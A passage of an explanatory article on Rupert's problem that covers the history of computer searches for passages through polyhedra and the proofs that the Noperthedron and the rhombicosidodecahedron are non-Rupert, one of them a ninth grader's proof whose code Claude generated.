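# The 2026 proofs that the rhombicosidodecahedron cannot pass through itself, and the one a Korean ninth grader wrote with Claude

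## What Jung posted and what question it answers

On 5 October 2026 Jung Gi-hyo, a ninth grader in South Korea, posted a paper titled "The Rhombicosidodecahedron Is Not Rupert" on the public research repository Zenodo and the code-sharing site GitHub. The paper gives a computer-assisted proof that no straight hole through the rhombicosidodecahedron, a solid with 62 faces, lets an identical copy pass. A written argument reduces the theorem to a finite number of checks, and a program carries them out. Jung told the newspaper Korea JoongAng Daily that Anthropic's AI model Claude generated the code.

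The problem goes back to a 17th-century bet about whether one can bore a tunnel through a cube and push a second cube of the same size through it. Surprisingly, this is possible. Mathematicians have since asked the same question about many other solids and have found tunnels through most of the familiar ones. Proving that a solid has no tunnel is much harder, because the proof has to exclude every direction in which one might drill and every way of turning the copy. Before August 2025 nobody had managed this for any convex polyhedron, that is, any solid with flat faces and no dents.

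### Rupert's property

A solid has Rupert's property, or "is Rupert", if one can cut a straight hole through it that lets an identical copy pass and leaves the solid in one piece. A solid without the property is non-Rupert. Some authors write "nopert" instead. The software engineer Tom Murphy made that word from "Rupert" and "nope", according to Quanta Magazine's *First Shape Found That Can’t Pass Through Itself*.

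Steininger and Yurkevich (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to Rupert's problem*, adapt a stricter wording from earlier work. A copy of the solid travels along an endless straight line and removes everything it sweeps through from the original. The solid is Rupert if, for some position of the copy and some direction of travel, the interior of the remainder is connected and contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point. Such a loop runs around the tunnel.

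This definition is awkward to calculate with, so people who work on the problem use shadows. A solid's shadow is its flat outline seen from one direction, technically its orthogonal projection onto a plane. A cube's shadow is a square when seen face on and a regular hexagon when seen along the line between two opposite corners. The square fits inside the hexagon with a thin margin all round, which proves that the cube is Rupert. In general, a convex solid is Rupert if one of its shadows fits strictly inside another, a rule that Fredriksson (2022), in *Optimizing for the Rupert property*, takes from a 2017 paper by Jerrard, Wetzel and Yuan. Conversely, every convex solid that is Rupert has two such shadows.

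The two definitions agree. First, if a copy can travel through the solid in some direction, its shadow along that direction stays the same as it moves, so the tunnel must be at least as wide as that shadow at every depth. Because material surrounds the tunnel on all sides, the copy's shadow lies inside the solid's shadow without touching its edge.

Conversely, if two copies of the solid are turned so that one shadow lies strictly inside the other, we can drill a tunnel along the line of sight through the copy with the larger shadow, using the smaller shadow as the tunnel's cross-section. The rest of the larger shadow forms a closed ring around the tunnel, and the solid has some thickness behind every point of the ring's interior. The drilled solid therefore stays in one piece, and the other copy can slide through it.

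One shadow must fit strictly inside the other. If the edges were allowed to touch, every solid would count as Rupert, because two copies turned the same way cast identical shadows. Drilling a tunnel of that shape would remove the entire solid. A ball is not Rupert because all its shadows are equal discs, so it has only this trivial fit. The conjectures below concern only polyhedra, which excludes balls.

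A pose is one choice of orientations for the two copies of the solid. A passage is a pose in which one copy's shadow fits strictly inside the other's. A single passage proves that a solid is Rupert, and anyone can verify it by checking that every corner of one shadow lies strictly inside the other. A proof that a solid is non-Rupert has to rule out infinitely many poses.

### The solid

The rhombicosidodecahedron is one of the 13 Archimedean solids, which have regular polygons of at least two kinds as faces and the same arrangement of faces at every vertex. It has 20 triangles, 30 squares and 12 pentagons, with 60 vertices and 120 edges. A triangle, a square, a pentagon and another square meet, in that order, at each vertex. MathWorld's entry is titled *Small Rhombicosidodecahedron* because there is also a "great" rhombicosidodecahedron, which papers on Rupert's property usually call the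 truncated icosidodecahedron. That solid can pass through itself.

Adding a regular dodecahedron to a regular icosahedron produces the solid. The two share a centre, and the corners of each point towards the faces of the other. Every point is treated as an arrow from the centre, and each arrow of the dodecahedron is added to each arrow of the icosahedron. The dodecahedron supplies the 12 pentagons and the icosahedron the 20 triangles. Each of the dodecahedron's 30 edges pairs with a perpendicular edge of the icosahedron, and each pair produces a square.

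The coordinates involve the golden ratio, τ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. For a solid with edges of length 2, centred on the origin, the vertices are

(±1, ±1, ±τ³), (±τ², ±τ, ±2τ) and (±(2 + τ), 0, ±τ²),

with every choice of signs, together with the points that result from moving the three coordinates round in a cycle. This gives 24, 24 and 12 vertices. Since τ² = τ + 1, each coordinate is a whole number plus a whole multiple of τ, and a program can calculate with such numbers exactly, without rounding.

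The solid is also quite round. If its edges have length 1, every vertex is about 2.23 from the centre, by MathWorld's formula, and the nearest faces, the pentagons, are about 2.06 from it. Every shadow contains a circle of radius 2.06 and fits within one of radius 2.23, which leaves little room for one shadow inside another. Roundness alone does not rule out a passage, since the truncated icosahedron, the shape of a soccer ball, is similarly round and is Rupert.

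The solid's symmetry about its centre is more useful for a proof. The list of vertices includes every combination of signs, so whenever (x, y, z) is a vertex, (−x, −y, −z) is one too. Each shadow therefore looks the same after a half turn about its centre, so anyone looking for a passage can assume that the two shadows share a centre. Steininger and Yurkevich prove this as follows.

If the smaller shadow fits strictly inside the larger one, it also fits with their centres aligned. Suppose it fits with its centre somewhat to the left. A half turn about the larger shadow's centre leaves the larger shadow unchanged, so it moves the smaller shadow to another position inside the larger one. Because the smaller shadow also has half-turn symmetry, it has the same tilt in the new position, and its centre is now as far to the right as it was to the left. Halfway between these two positions, the smaller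 shadow is exactly centred. Each of its points is then the midpoint of two points inside the larger shadow, and lies inside as well because the larger shadow is convex.

This reduces the number of quantities that describe a pose. Two angles, θ and φ, fix the direction from which one views a solid, much as longitude and latitude fix a point on a globe, and each copy needs its own pair. A fifth angle, α, turns one shadow in the plane relative to the other. There is no need for a sixth, because turning both shadows together does not affect whether one fits inside the other. For a solid without central symmetry, two more numbers would have to describe how far to slide one shadow across the other, making seven in all. The rhombicosidodecahedron needs only the five angles, and it is Rupert exactly when some choice of them satisfies

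R(α) M(θ₁, φ₁) P ⊂ interior of M(θ₂, φ₂) P.

Here P is the set of vertices, and the right-hand side is the interior of the polygon that the projected vertices span. The projection M(θ, φ) sends a point (x, y, z) to the point (−x sin θ + y cos θ, −x cos θ cos φ − y sin θ cos φ + z sin φ) in the plane, and R(α) rotates the plane by the angle α. The angles θ₁, θ₂ and α range over a full turn, and φ₁ and φ₂ over a half turn. Jung's theorem is that no choice of these five angles satisfies the condition.

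### A wager and two conjectures

The Korea JoongAng Daily article opens with the claim that Jung may have disproved a "300-year-old mathematical conjecture." That phrase combines three statements of different ages, and Jung's paper is about only one of them.

The oldest is the wager of Prince Rupert of the Rhine, a nephew of Charles I who commanded the Royalist forces in the English Civil War. He bet that one could cut a hole through a cube large enough for another cube of the same size to pass through. John Wallis, the professor of geometry at Oxford, told the story and proved Rupert right. The bet was only about the cube, and no later result has overturned it.

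Wallis published this account in 1693, the date Quanta Magazine gives, but Zeng (2026), in *A stellated tetrahedron that is probably not Rupert*, dates the Latin book to 1685. The title page of Wallis's *De algebra tractatus* shows that the Latin volume came out at Oxford in 1693, as an enlarged version of a work he had published in English in 1685. Zeng quotes Wallis's praise of Rupert's ingenuity in Latin, so the quotation belongs to the 1693 volume. In *A Letter of Dr. Wallis, Dated Oxford, Sept. 6. 1697*, Wallis corrected several numbers in chapter 109, where he had shown how to perforate the cube, and added that the errors did not spoil the demonstration.

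The general conjecture is much more recent. In 2017 Jerrard, Wetzel and Yuan showed that all five Platonic solids are Rupert and suggested, "with a certain hesitancy" (quoted in Zeng), that every convex polyhedron might be. Yuan stated the conjecture more firmly a year later, in a paper with Chai and Zamfirescu. The newspaper calls this conjecture "the Rupert property", although the property is something that a particular solid has or lacks. Steininger and Yurkevich (2026) refuted the conjecture in *A convex polyhedron without Rupert's property*, first posted in August 2025, by constructing a counterexample with 90 vertices, the Noperthedron.

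In December 2021, the same two mathematicians conjectured, based on statistical evidence from their computer searches, that the rhombicosidodecahedron is not Rupert. If true, this would make the 2017 conjecture false, and in 2022 Fredriksson printed the two side by side as contradictory. The discovery of another solid that is not Rupert, the Noperthedron, disproved the 2017 conjecture without settling whether the rhombicosidodecahedron is Rupert. In April 2026, Zeng still described the 2021 conjecture as open to the best of his knowledge.

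Jung's paper confirms the 2021 conjecture. By the time Jung posted it, the Noperthedron had refuted the 2017 conjecture more than a year earlier, so the rhombicosidodecahedron was not the first counterexample. Nor was Jung the first to prove the 2021 conjecture, because B. Hervay had posted a computer-assisted proof the week before. MathWorld credits the result to Hervay and lists Jung's paper and a program by O. Smith as other computer-assisted treatments. The order of events is as follows:

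- 1693: Wallis publishes the story of Rupert's wager in Latin, with a proof that a cube can pass through an equal cube.
- 2017: Jerrard, Wetzel and Yuan conjecture that every convex polyhedron is Rupert.
- December 2021: Steininger and Yurkevich conjecture that the rhombicosidodecahedron is not.
- August 2025: Steininger and Yurkevich post their proof that the Noperthedron is non-Rupert, which refutes the 2017 conjecture.
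- 28 September 2026: Hervay posts "Non-Rupertness of the Rhombicosidodecahedron", which proves the 2021 conjecture.
- 5 October 2026: Jung posts "The Rhombicosidodecahedron Is Not Rupert".
- 2026, day and month not given by MathWorld: Smith publishes the program Nopert.jl on GitHub.

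## Searching for a passage: from the cube to the rhombicosidodecahedron

School geometry is enough to find a passage through the cube, which proves that the cube is Rupert. Since 2021, people have relied on computer searches to look for passages through rounder solids.

### The cube

Seen along the line between two opposite corners, a cube with edges of length 1 has a regular hexagon as its outline, formed by six of the edges. Every edge makes the same angle with this line, with cosine 1/√3, so every edge casts a shadow of length √(1 − 1/3) = √(2/3) ≈ 0.816, which is the side length of the hexagon.

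Suppose this hexagon has side s and is centred at the origin, with two corners at (s, 0) and (−s, 0). An upright square with the same centre can grow until its top right corner (h, h) reaches the slanting side that runs down to (s, 0). That side lies on the line y = √3(s − x), so h = √3(s − h), and the square has side 2h = (3 − √3)s. Since s = √(2/3), this is √6 − √2 ≈ 1.035. The cube's face-on shadow is a square of side 1, so it fits inside the hexagon with about 3.5% to spare.

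Pieter Nieuwland, a Dutch mathematician who died in 1794, found a better direction about 16 degrees away from the long diagonal. *On Nieuwland Numbers and Polar Duality* (Satheeskumar and Benoit, 2026) gives it in coordinates. Let the cube have corners (±1, ±1, ±1), so that its edges have length 2. The points (−½, 1, −1), (1, 1, ½), (½, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, −½) each lie on an edge of the cube and form a square with sides of 3√2/2 ≈ 2.121. Because this square lies inside the cube and is perpendicular to the direction (−2, 1, 2), the cube's shadow in that direction contains the square at full size. A second cube can therefore pass through if its edges are shorter than 2.121, which is 3√2/4 ≈ 1.061 times the edge length of the first.

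### Nieuwland numbers

This limit is the cube's Nieuwland number. Every solid has a Nieuwland number of at least 1, because a slightly smaller copy always fits, and a solid is Rupert exactly when its number exceeds 1. Any passage gives a lower bound, but an upper bound is much harder to prove because the proof has to cover every pose. Until August 2026, the cube was the only Rupert solid whose exact number mathematicians knew.

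Two proofs that the octahedron's number is also 3√2/4 then appeared within a month. Satheeskumar and Benoit used the fact that the cube and the octahedron are duals, meaning that the faces of one correspond to the vertices of the other. They found a condition under which a passage for one solid turns into a passage for its dual, and showed that it holds in both directions between the cube and the octahedron.

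Steininger and Yurkevich (2026), in *The Nieuwland number of the Octahedron*, compared shadows directly. If one shadow fits inside another, it has a smaller area and a smaller diameter, which is the longest distance between two of its points. If the shadows share a centre, the largest triangle with one corner at that centre also cannot be bigger in the inner shadow. When the outer shadow of the octahedron has six corners, these conditions hold only if the two viewing directions are the same up to symmetry, so there is no passage. A passage therefore requires an outer shadow with four corners, and every such shadow fits inside a square of side √2. An octahedron enlarged by a factor of more than 3√2/4 casts no shadow that fits into this square.

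An argument of this kind might also work for the rhombicosidodecahedron. If some quantity were always larger for the outer of two nested shadows, but had the same value for every shadow of the solid, then no shadow could fit inside another, just as with a ball. Steininger and Yurkevich leave open whether such a quantity exists.

### A problem that a computer can settle in principle

In their 2021 paper, Steininger and Yurkevich proved that Rupert's problem is decidable for every polyhedron with algebraic coordinates, meaning that some procedure always stops with the correct yes-or-no answer. A number is algebraic if it solves a polynomial equation with integer coefficients, as √2 and the golden ratio do.

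They start with the outline of the larger shadow. Only some of the solid's vertices lie on it, and the procedure goes through every possible list of these vertices in order. Let Q₁, Q₂, … be the outline's corners, counted anticlockwise. A point P lies strictly inside exactly when it is to the left of every side, which is the condition

det(Qᵢ − P, Qᵢ₊₁ − P) > 0

for each i. Every vertex of the smaller shadow has to satisfy all of these inequalities. They contain sines and cosines of the unknown angles, but one can replace each pair (cos α, sin α) by ((1 − t²)/(1 + t²), 2t/(1 + t²)) and multiply out the denominators. This leaves polynomial inequalities of degree at most 22, and general algorithms can decide whether such a system has a solution. If the coordinates involve the golden ratio, τ becomes another unknown, with its own equation τ² = τ + 1.

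The procedure is infeasible for the rhombicosidodecahedron. Steininger and Yurkevich expected symmetry to reduce the possible outlines to no more than 50, but each would still require a system of up to 3,600 inequalities in six unknowns. They estimated that a computer would have a chance of finishing only if the system had fewer than 20.

### The random search of 2021

Their practical method looks for passages at random:

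1. Draw a batch of viewing directions, spread evenly over the sphere.
2. Compute the solid's shadow from each direction, along with its area, perimeter and diameter.
3. Go through all pairs of shadows and keep a pair only if the first shadow is smaller than the second in all three measures. Otherwise it cannot fit.
4. For each remaining pair, run an algorithm that Bernard Chazelle published in 1983, which decides whether one polygon fits inside another after turning and sliding. For solids with central symmetry, turning is enough.
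5. Stop if a pair fits. If none does, draw a new batch.

If a solid is Rupert, this search will eventually find a passage. A shadow that fits strictly inside another still fits after a small enough change of angles, so every passage lies in a small region of other passages. Each random draw has some chance of landing in that region. But the search cannot show that a solid is not Rupert, because it runs forever when there is no passage to find.

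The search found passages for all five Platonic solids and ten of the 13 Archimedean solids in less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The passage for one of the ten, the truncated icosidodecahedron, was new. Steininger and Yurkevich also tried the Catalan solids, which are the duals of the Archimedean solids, and the Johnson solids, which are the 92 other convex polyhedra with regular faces, not counting prisms and antiprisms. They found passages for nine of the 13 Catalan solids and 82 of the Johnson solids, and they checked the passages for the Platonic, Archimedean and Catalan solids with rigorous error bounds. That left 17 solids for which they had found no passage.

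### The statistics behind the conjecture

A failure to find a passage might only mean that the search was too short. To help judge this, Steininger and Yurkevich estimated the probability that two random shadows of a solid fit one inside the other, which they call its "Rupertness". They tested the 14 Platonic and Archimedean solids that have central symmetry, with at least ten million pairs of shadows for each. Some of their results are below, with the largest scale factor they found for a passage.

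| Solid | Pairs tested | Pairs that fit | Share | Best scale factor found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octahedron | 10 million | 1,195,417 | 11.95% | 1.060640 |
| Cube | 10 million | 657,337 | 6.57% | 1.060659 |
| Dodecahedron | 10 million | 230,918 | 2.31% | 1.010818 |
| Icosidodecahedron | 10 million | 40,046 | 0.400% | 1.000878 |
| Truncated icosidodecahedron | 10 million | 16,394 | 0.164% | 1.002048 |
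| Truncated icosahedron | 10 million | 10,813 | 0.108% | 1.001955 |
| Truncated dodecahedron | 10 million | 7,583 | 0.0758% | 1.001612 |
| Rhombicosidodecahedron | 100 million | 0 | 0% | none |

The 100 million pairs produced no passages. They would have produced about 75,000 if the rhombicosidodecahedron had the same Rupertness as the truncated dodecahedron, the lowest of the others. If each pair had even a 7 in 100 million chance of producing a passage, a search of this size would find none less than once in a thousand times. Steininger and Yurkevich concluded, at 99.9% confidence, that the rhombicosidodecahedron's Rupertness is less than a ten-thousandth of the truncated dodecahedron's.

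This is good evidence that the solid is unusual, but it only sets an upper limit on the probability and cannot show that the probability is zero. The conjecture is also limited to this solid. Steininger and Yurkevich had not computed these statistics for the other 16 solids without a known passage, and thought a longer search might well find passages for them.

### Climbing towards a better fit

They were right about seven of the 17. In 2022 Fredriksson replaced random sampling with optimisation. His program computes the largest scale factor ρ at which one shadow fits inside another, then adjusts the viewing directions to increase ρ. Any value above 1 means there is a passage. Unlike a yes-or-no test of whether the shadow fits, this method can use a near miss, which shows in which direction to move.

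The program has to compute ρ many times, and Fredriksson used a trick from a 1998 paper by Agarwal, Amenta and Sharir to do so. Turning a shadow by an angle α, enlarging it by ρ and sliding it by (u, v) sends the point (x, y) to

(xs − yt + u, xt + ys + v), where s = ρ cos α and t = ρ sin α.

These expressions contain no products of the four unknowns s, t, u and v, so requiring every corner of one shadow to stay inside every edge of the other gives a list of linear inequalities, whose solutions form a four-dimensional polytope. The largest value of ρ² = s² + t² occurs at a corner of the polytope, so the program lists the corners and picks the one with the largest ρ². This leaves four angles to adjust, two for each viewing direction. The most successful method for adjusting them was Nelder–Mead, which keeps five trial points and repeatedly tries to replace the worst with a better one.

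Starting from five values of each angle, or 625 combinations, the program recovered all the known results for these families in seconds. It also found passages for two more Catalan solids, the triakis tetrahedron and the pentagonal icositetrahedron, and for five more Johnson solids. For the ten remaining solids, Fredriksson increased the grid to 21 values per angle, or almost 200,000 starting points. The search took a couple of days for each solid and found no passages.

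Tom Murphy, the software engineer who coined "nopert", searched more widely. From 2024 he generated hundreds of millions of polyhedra, according to Quanta Magazine. Some were random, some had all their vertices on a sphere and some had special symmetries. In others he moved one vertex to spoil a passage he had already found. His program quickly found a passage through nearly every polyhedron. Other people who wrote such programs also noticed that a passage turns up either almost at once or not at all. Since solids that resist a search are evidently rare, the few that did seemed more likely to have no passage.

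Fredriksson had suggested that searches might be missing some passages because of limited numerical precision. Gosain and Grimmer (2025), in *Some New Insights from Highly Optimized Polyhedral Passages*, tested this with a more accurate method. For a fixed pose, the largest scale factor is the smallest number in a finite list, with one entry for each pair of a corner of the inner shadow and an edge of the outer one. As the pose changes, a different pair can become the tightest, so the graph of the largest scale factor has sharp creases. Gosain and Grimmer found that its peaks always lie on these creases, where ordinary gradient methods work badly. Their program replaces each entry with a linear approximation near the current pose, computes the best step within a small radius, and shrinks the radius if the step does not help. It stops when the radius falls below 10⁻¹². They then recomputed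 the results with 50 digits.

This improved the best known passages for more than half of the Platonic, Archimedean and Catalan solids. For the tetrahedron, the search returned 1.014611872…, which had enough digits for Gosain and Grimmer to recognise it as √6/(1 + √2) and write down an exact passage with this scale factor. No one yet knows whether a larger factor is possible.

They spent 180 hours of computing time on each unsolved solid and found no new passage. For the rhombicosidodecahedron, the best value was 0.99999999999. A search that finds no passage should end close to 1, because every solid reaches exactly 1 in a coincident pose, where the two shadows are identical. Grimmer told Quanta Magazine that in a longer run, his desktop computer worked on this solid for two weeks. "That one just seems to resist any attempt," he said.

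Gosain and Grimmer state the 2021 conjecture as if it also covered the snub cube and the snub dodecahedron. Steininger and Yurkevich did not include those two solids, but the wider version has turned out to be true too.

### Which solids remain

In 2026 Murphy used Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that the snub cube and the snub dodecahedron are non-Rupert, as MathWorld's *Snub Cube* and *Snub Dodecahedron* report. Together with the proofs for the rhombicosidodecahedron, these results settle the question for all the Archimedean solids. Zeng's April 2026 totals for the Catalan and Johnson solids match Fredriksson's from 2022.

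| Family | Solids | Known to be Rupert | Proved non-Rupert | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platonic | 5 | 5 | none | none |
| Archimedean | 13 | 10 | rhombicosidodecahedron, snub cube, snub dodecahedron | none |
| Catalan | 13 | 11 | none | deltoidal hexecontahedron, pentagonal hexecontahedron |
| Johnson | 92 | 87 | none | J72, J73, J74, J75, J77 |

The seven open cases are all related to solids that now have a proof. The deltoidal hexecontahedron is the dual of the rhombicosidodecahedron, and the pentagonal hexecontahedron is the dual of the snub dodecahedron. The other five are Johnson solids, made by turning or removing caps of the rhombicosidodecahedron. A cap is a pentagon and the ring of triangles and squares around it, and it can be cut off and glued back on after a turn of 36 degrees. J72 to J75 have one, two or three caps turned, while J77 has one cap turned and the opposite one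 missing. J76 has one cap missing and none turned, but Fredriksson found a passage for it, with a scale factor of 1.000269.

The two Catalan solids have non-Rupert duals, but this does not prove that they are non-Rupert themselves. In 2021 Steininger and Yurkevich asked whether a centrally symmetric Archimedean solid is Rupert exactly when its dual is, as was true in every case they had solved. The rule fails without central symmetry. The snub cube is non-Rupert, but Fredriksson found a passage for its dual, the pentagonal icositetrahedron. The snub dodecahedron also lacks central symmetry, so its dual may or may not be Rupert. Their question covers the deltoidal hexecontahedron, the dual of the centrally symmetric rhombicosidodecahedron, but remains unanswered.

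### How simple can a non-Rupert solid be?

The Noperthedron has 90 vertices, the rhombicosidodecahedron has 60, and the snub cube has 24. Zeng looked for something much simpler and proposed a solid with eight vertices, 18 edges and 12 triangular faces.

He starts with a regular tetrahedron with corners (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and raises a low pyramid on each face. The tips of the pyramids are (−a, −a, −a), (−a, a, a), (a, −a, a) and (a, a, −a). The solid is still a tetrahedron at a = 1/3, where the tips lie in the faces, and becomes a cube at a = 1. Both are Rupert, and so is the triakis tetrahedron at a = 0.6, although the best scale factor found for it is only 1.000004. For values of a between 0.5 and 0.57, Fredriksson's program finds no passage. Zeng picked a = 11/20 from this range because it is a convenient number and conjectured that the solid is non-Rupert.

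He then excluded whole regions of poses, which the earlier searches had not done. For a small box of angles, he worked out how far the corners of each shadow can move. He shrank the inner shadow and enlarged the outer one to allow for this movement. If the shrunken shadow still does not fit inside the enlarged one, no pose in the box can be a passage. Otherwise the program cuts the box into 32 smaller ones and tries again. After about two days, the program had excluded 88% of the space of poses.

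More computing time would raise this figure but would not complete a proof. Near a coincident pose, the two shadows are almost the same, so even a tiny allowance makes one fit inside the other. The boxes there would have to keep shrinking forever, and Zeng had no separate argument for these poses. His solid is a plausible candidate for the simplest non-Rupert polyhedron, but he does not claim that it is the simplest.

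### Why a failed search proves nothing

A search tests finitely many of the infinitely many possible poses. A failed test excludes only that pose, unless someone also calculates how far the failure extends around it, as Zeng did. Steininger and Yurkevich, Fredriksson, and Gosain and Grimmer did not calculate this in their searches. Optimisation explores more of the possible poses than random sampling, but it moves to the nearest local optimum and can miss a better one elsewhere.

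A longer run makes a large region of passages less likely. But the region could be very small, and nobody has a practical lower limit for its size that would tell a searcher when to stop. The triakis tetrahedron, for example, has a passage, but the best one known through a model one metre across leaves room for a copy only about four thousandths of a millimetre larger. Steininger and Yurkevich's program had failed to find a passage through this solid, which was still unresolved in 2021, like the rhombicosidodecahedron.

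## The first solid proved to have no passage, and why its proof did not carry over

In August 2025 Jakob Steininger of Statistics Austria and Sergey Yurkevich of the Vienna company A&R TECH proved that the Noperthedron has no passage. They designed this solid to make the proof easier, after their method failed for the rhombicosidodecahedron.

### The Noperthedron

The Noperthedron grows out of three points:

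C₁ = (152024884, 0, 210152163) / 259375205 ≈ (0.586, 0, 0.810)

C₂ = (0.6632738028, 0.6106948881, 0.3980949609)

C₃ = (0.8193990033, 0.5298215096, 0.1230614493)

Turning a point about the vertical axis in steps of 24 degrees gives a ring of 15 points. Reflecting the ring through the centre, so that (x, y, z) becomes (−x, −y, −z), gives another 15. Each of the three points produces 30 vertices, so the solid has 90. C₁ and its images are exactly 1 from the centre, and the other vertices are between 0.98 and 0.99 from it. Scientific American likens the solid to an inflated cylinder, with large faces at the top and bottom and 150 triangles around the side.

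### What such a proof needs

Any proof of this kind has five parts:

1. Use the solid's symmetry to reduce the range of poses.
2. Cover the remaining poses with finitely many boxes, which are small regions of the space of poses.
3. Find a test that rules out a whole box at once.
4. Find a separate argument for the coincident poses, in which the two shadows are identical and the ordinary test cannot work.
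5. Make sure that rounding errors cannot make a false inequality look true.

### Symmetry and boxes

The Noperthedron looks the same after a turn of 24 degrees about its axis, so θ₁ and θ₂ each need to cover only 24 degrees instead of 360. This makes the space of poses 15 × 15 = 225 times smaller. Every shadow also looks the same after a half turn, which halves the range of α.

One more saving comes from looking at the solid from behind, which gives the mirror image of its outline. If one shadow fits inside another, their mirror images fit too. A passage in which we see the outer copy from below therefore gives another in which we see it from above, and φ₂ needs to run only from 0 to 90 degrees. The remaining ranges are

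0 ≤ θ₁, θ₂ ≤ 2π/15, 0 ≤ φ₁ ≤ π, 0 ≤ φ₂ ≤ π/2 and −π/2 ≤ α ≤ π/2,

which is 1/900 of the original space. Steininger and Yurkevich widen these ranges slightly, to decimals such as 0.42 and 3.15, so that a program can store the endpoints exactly.

For the two theorems below, a box is the set of all poses whose five angles each differ from those of a central pose by at most a number ε. The program starts with the whole range. Like Zeng's program, it cuts up any box that it cannot rule out and tries again with the pieces. It can divide the range of a single angle into equal parts or halve all five ranges at once. The proof is complete when the program has ruled out every box that it has not cut up.

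### The global theorem

A simple test rules out most boxes. If some corner of the inner shadow lies outside the outer shadow, the pose is not a passage. If the corner is so far outside that no pose in the box can bring it back in, the box contains no passage.

To measure how far a corner sticks out, we choose a direction in the plane, given by an arrow w of length 1. The scalar product ⟨a, w⟩ is how far a point a lies in that direction. If the inner shadow of a vertex S of the solid lies farther in the direction w than every corner of the outer shadow, it is outside the outer shadow.

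Write M₁ and M₂ for the projections of the inner and outer copies at the central pose, and R for the rotation by α. Write ∂θ and ∂φ for the rates of change as θ and φ vary, and R′ for the rate of change of R. The global theorem concerns a centrally symmetric convex polyhedron whose farthest vertices are at distance 1 from the centre. It uses the quantities

G = ⟨RM₁S, w⟩ − ε(|⟨R′M₁S, w⟩| + |⟨R ∂θM₁S, w⟩| + |⟨R ∂φM₁S, w⟩|) − (9/2)ε²

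H(P) = ⟨M₂P, w⟩ + ε(|⟨∂θM₂P, w⟩| + |⟨∂φM₂P, w⟩|) + 2ε².

If G is greater than H(P) for every vertex P, the box contains no passage.

G is a lower limit on how far the shadow of S lies in the direction w for every pose in the box, and H(P) is the corresponding upper limit for the outer shadow of P. The ε terms allow for the point moving at its speed at the central pose, and the ε² terms allow for changes in that speed. If a function depends on n angles and none of its second derivatives exceeds 1 in size, changing every angle by up to ε adds at most n²ε²/2 to the first-order change. This gives the constant 9/2 for the inner shadow, which depends on three angles, and 2 for the outer shadow, which depends on two.

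The paper uses the octahedron with vertices (±1, 0, 0), (0, ±1, 0) and (0, 0, ±1) as an example. The octahedron is Rupert, but the theorem can still rule out individual boxes. The inner shadow is the view from above, a square with a corner at (1, 0). The outer shadow is the view along the direction (1, 1, 1), a regular hexagon whose right-hand side lies at x = √2/2 ≈ 0.707. If w points to the right, the corner of the square sticks out past that side by about 0.293.

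This corner is already as far to the right as its vertex can get, so small changes in the angles move it mainly up or down. All the first-order terms in G are zero, and G = 1 − 4.5ε². The side of the hexagon can move to the right, and the largest H(P) is 0.707 + 0.707ε + 2ε². For ε = 0.16, or about 9 degrees, G is 0.885 and the largest H(P) is 0.871, so the theorem rules out every pose within 9 degrees of this one in all five angles. For ε = 0.17, G is 0.870 and the largest H(P) is 0.885, so the theorem no longer applies. The larger box may still contain no passage, but a program would have to divide it into smaller boxes to check.

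A simpler test would use only the greatest distance that any point of a shadow can move within the box, which is less than √5 ε for the inner shadow and √2 ε for the outer one. The corner would then have to stick out by (√5 + √2)ε ≈ 3.65ε, so the box in the example could reach only to ε = 0.080. The global theorem uses the actual speeds, which makes the box slightly more than twice as wide. In five dimensions this multiplies its volume by about 36, so far fewer boxes are needed.

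### Why smaller boxes are not enough

At a coincident pose, no corner of one shadow lies outside the other, so there is no gap to measure. In a box that contains such a pose, G cannot exceed every H(P), however small ε is.

There are also infinitely many of these poses. Whenever θ₁ = θ₂, φ₁ = φ₂ and α = 0, the two copies have the same orientation and cast the same shadow. Every viewing direction gives one such pose, so together they form a two-dimensional surface in the five-dimensional space. Each time a program halves the width of the boxes along this surface, it needs about four times as many to cover the surface, and the global theorem cannot rule out any of them. This is why Zeng's program could not finish.

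Steininger and Yurkevich call a solid "locally Rupert" if it has passages arbitrarily close to coincident poses. They showed that not every Rupert solid is locally Rupert by constructing a second solid with 90 vertices, the Ruperthedron, in the same way as the Noperthedron but from three other points. It has a passage that leaves room for a copy 0.3% larger, but none in which |θ₁ − θ₂|, |φ₁ − φ₂| and |α| are all at most 0.0006. A proof that a solid has no passage therefore has to cover all poses, not only those near the two-dimensional surface of coincident poses.

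### The local theorem

For boxes around the coincident poses, Steininger and Yurkevich compare distances from the centre. Suppose we view both copies from almost the same direction and one shadow fits strictly inside the other. For a vertex P at a corner of the outline, the inner shadow of P lies close to its outer shadow, but strictly inside the outer outline. If the outer shadow of P is the farthest point from the centre in its neighbourhood, the inner shadow of P must be nearer to the centre.

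The theorem uses three vertices P₁, P₂ and P₃ for which this cannot happen all at once. Let X₁ and X₂ be arrows of length 1 that point from the solid's centre towards the viewer, for the inner and outer copies. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance of a shadow from the centre satisfies

|MP|² = |P|² − ⟨X, P⟩².

Here ⟨X, P⟩ is the height of P, measured towards the viewer. When a vertex on the viewer's side gets higher, its shadow moves nearer to the centre. A passage would therefore require

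⟨X₁, Pᵢ⟩ > ⟨X₂, Pᵢ⟩ for i = 1, 2, 3.

Now suppose that X₂ = aP₁ + bP₂ + cP₃ with positive numbers a, b and c. Multiplying the three inequalities by these numbers and adding them gives

⟨X₁, X₂⟩ > ⟨X₂, X₂⟩ = 1.

But ⟨X₁, X₂⟩ is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it cannot be greater than 1. The three inequalities therefore cannot all hold, and there is no passage. Steininger and Yurkevich give this short version of the argument in their September 2026 paper on the octahedron and note that Jason Reed and David Renshaw also found it. The original proof expressed both arrows as combinations of the three vertices and used matrices.

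To cover a whole box, the local theorem requires all of this to hold with a margin. In the simplest case, in which the same three vertices serve for both copies, the conditions are as follows:

- **Same side:** the three vertices all lie on the viewer's side, with ⟨X, Pᵢ⟩ > √2 ε, or all lie on the far side by the same margin.
- **Around the centre:** the triangle formed by their shadows contains the centre. The quantity ⟨R(π/2)MP₁, MP₂⟩, which is twice the area of the triangle between the centre and two of the shadows, must exceed 2ε(√2 + ε). The same must hold for the pairs P₂, P₃ and P₃, P₁.
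- **Locally farthest:** each of the three shadows is farther from the centre than any nearby point of the outer shadow.

The same-side and around-the-centre conditions ensure that the viewing direction is a positive combination of the three vertices. To check that a vertex Q is locally farthest, the program compares it with every other vertex Q′ of the solid and requires

[⟨MQ, M(Q − Q′)⟩ − 2ε|Q − Q′|(√2 + ε)] / [(|MQ| + √2 ε)(|M(Q − Q′)| + 2√2 ε)] > (√5 ε + δ)/r.

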